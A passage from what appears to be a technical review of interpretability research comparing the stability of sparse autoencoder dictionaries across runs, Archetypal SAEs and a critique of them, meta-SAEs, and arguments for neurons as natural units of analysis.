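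Fel and colleagues found a stability of around 0.5 when they trained top-k SAEs on DINOv2 four times with different random seeds. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts remain and unrelated ones replace the other half. But the score is an average, and it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60°. Differences in granularity lower the score too. If one run has "dog" where another has "retriever" and "poodle", only one of the two breeds can pair with "dog".

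Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers should prioritize agreement between runs. On artificial data, where they knew the true features, this agreement reliably tracked how well the autoencoders recovered them. The result supports using agreement as a clue that an autoencoder has found the true features, although real activations may not have such a clear set.

Low agreement between runs can also mean that training stopped too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an experiment on a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction error settled by epoch 20, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 by chance.

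### Directions built from real activations

An ordinary SAE's dictionary directions can point anywhere in activation space, including regions where no image's feature vector falls. Fel and colleagues suspected that this freedom causes much of the instability. In their Archetypal SAE, every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations.

ImageNet gives DINOv2 about 250 million patch vectors, too many to average directly, so they first use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres c_j. Each dictionary direction is then

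d_i = Σ_j a_ij c_j + r_i

where the weights a_ij are never negative and add up to 1 for each direction. The strict version has no r_i. The relaxed version allows this small correction but limits its length. Training adjusts the weights and corrections, while the centres stay fixed.

The table gives their results on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. Convex NMF, like SemiNMF, is a variant of NMF that can handle negative activations.

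| Method | Share of variation rebuilt | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SemiNMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

On these figures, the relaxed version is as stable as the NMF variants and rebuilds the activations almost as well as a top-k SAE. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other vision models.

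They also ran two tests that don't compare runs. One measured the cosine between each category's weight vector and the closest dictionary direction. With 32,000 latents on a ResNet50, the average was 0.62 for the relaxed version and 0.31 for a top-k SAE. This suggests that the relaxed version's directions matter more to the classifier, but a dictionary with one whole-object direction per category would get a perfect score. In the other test, the SAE had to recover individual objects from collages of four. Accuracy on ResNet50 was 96% for the relaxed version and 82% for a top-k SAE. The dictionary had as many latents as there were kinds of object, so the researchers had supplied the right number of concepts.

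### Did the constraint make the runs agree?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the stability to the starting point. In the reference code, each direction begins at one of the k-means centres, and every run uses the same centres, so the two dictionaries are identical before training. Ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that start differently converge. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data lead to a particular answer.

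To separate the two causes, they initialised an ordinary top-k SAE with the same k-means centres. They used DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, from the original paper's public example, and activations from one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Distance here is one minus stability, so lower is better.

| Training | Distance, DINOv2 | Variation rebuilt, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variation rebuilt, Pythia |
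|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Top-k, start from k-means centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone gave more stable dictionaries than the archetypal method. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the constraint inside the archetypal method and got identical results. As they note, this produces the same model as the last row, so it isn't independent evidence.

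They then gave archetypal SAEs random starts. On Pythia, the distance between runs, this time measured to each direction's nearest neighbour, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary top-k SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed stabilisation in this setting.

Their other objection is that a large component shared by all activations makes all concepts look alike when compared by cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once we subtract their mean, (10, 0). In DINOv2, the average cosine between k-means centres was 0.30 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean and about zero afterwards. The original paper describes a standardisation step that would remove this problem, but they found no such step in the public notebook or code library. That doesn't establish which code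 produced the published table, and they say their main conclusion doesn't depend on this point.

The shared-start experiment is strong evidence that the original comparison was unfair, but weaker evidence that the constraint never helps. This is because the vision experiment covered one category, the random-start test covered only a language model, and both used a single set of training settings. The collage and class-weight results also don't depend on agreement between runs, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the method has other benefits. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

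### Latents made of other latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be split into simpler ones. It tests completeness and atomicity on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent repeats something already there and has to replace its counterpart instead of being added. On GPT-2, latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary (a cosine below 0.7 with every direction) tended to improve the reconstruction. When the dictionary grew from 768 latents to 1,536, 657 latents in the larger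 one, about 43%, met this criterion, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Widening a dictionary therefore adds missing features as well as splitting existing ones.

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

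The parts account for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they may miss much of what makes "Einstein" distinct. The researchers also had to choose the meta-SAE's width, and its latents resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar size. The experiment is good evidence that the large SAE's latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that the smaller ones are. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

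### The case for neurons

Identifying neurons doesn't require a second model, and the network applies ReLU to each neuron's value separately. Rotating the axes of activation space before that step would therefore change what the network computes. This means neurons can't be swapped for other directions in the way that a factorisation can swap one pair of concepts for another.

Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that such cases misled the field, including Cammarata, who helped find some of them. The cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report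 on the essay.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the new versions, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger versions had neurons for specific kinds of car. If neurons are the right units, a network's size helps determine the level of detail, and two classifiers trained on the same pictures can have different correct sets of concepts.

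The figure of 99% to 100% applies only to the modified networks. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, although Cammarata argues that even its least legible neurons grow into related concepts and don't mix arbitrary ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It also covers a language model, Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately) have one main job, but notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

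The other studies cover only language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one that clearly dominates, although some mix several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still do different things on different inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

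A readable neuron can also represent only part of a concept. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and InceptionV1 uses several neurons to represent "curve" as a whole. The number of neurons a person has to read can also grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open language models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

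Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the answer depends on which part of the network is examined. In a transformer, each layer's neurons add their output to a shared vector called the residual stream. Linsefors expects the residual stream to hold more features than it has dimensions, but doesn't expect this of the neurons. Discovery methods usually read a vision transformer's patch vectors from the residual stream, so the individual entries of a patch vector may not be natural units even if neurons are.

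### What different answers predict

The disagreement is easier to test if we spell out what each view predicts.

| View | Repeated runs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| One true decomposition exists | With enough data and training, runs from different starts converge, and extra latents don't keep producing new divisions | One division predicts the effect of changes better than all others |
| Several levels are equally real | Runs agree at each level, and the fine concepts combine into the coarse ones | Changing "dog" affects every breed and changing "retriever" affects one, both reliably |
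| The right level depends on the question | Runs can divide features differently and still be equally useful | The division that predicts best varies with the effect one wants to predict |

SAE runs agree little with one another, and less as width increases, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary SAEs are converging on one true list of concepts. Such a list may still exist, because the low agreement could come from training that is too short or a sparsity penalty that favours mixtures. To test whether several levels are real, researchers could train several dictionaries at each width and check whether the same hierarchy returns, but few studies have done this. The view that the level depends on the question is hard to refute with stability results, because it fits almost any of them.

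Interventions haven't shown that one set of concepts is correct either. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can steer a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, so successful steering can't show that either kind of unit is the correct one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers language models towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Testing it at one strength would have revealed only one of those effects and could easily have suggested that the direction stood for a single concept.

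### Why a stable concept can still merge parts

Suppose we apply the strict archetypal constraint to the car example with only the three mixed positions, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Every direction must be an average of these vectors, which rules out "wheel" (1, 0) and "paintwork" (0, 1). The only exact solution is "mostly wheel" and "mostly paintwork". Every successful run would return this pair, so stability would be 1, but both concepts would still mix the two features.

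Merging concepts can even make a result more stable. In the earlier example of fur and head, a method that returns a single direction with the smallest squared error finds the one halfway between them from any starting point. If it returns two directions, several pairs fit equally well, so runs can disagree. An analyst who keeps only the concepts found in every run may therefore keep the coarser ones.

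Repeating the run on more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because the wheels and the paintwork still appear together at every position. A picture of a spare wheel leaning against a wall would add a position such as (3, 0), and the "mostly wheel" concept would then no longer include paintwork.
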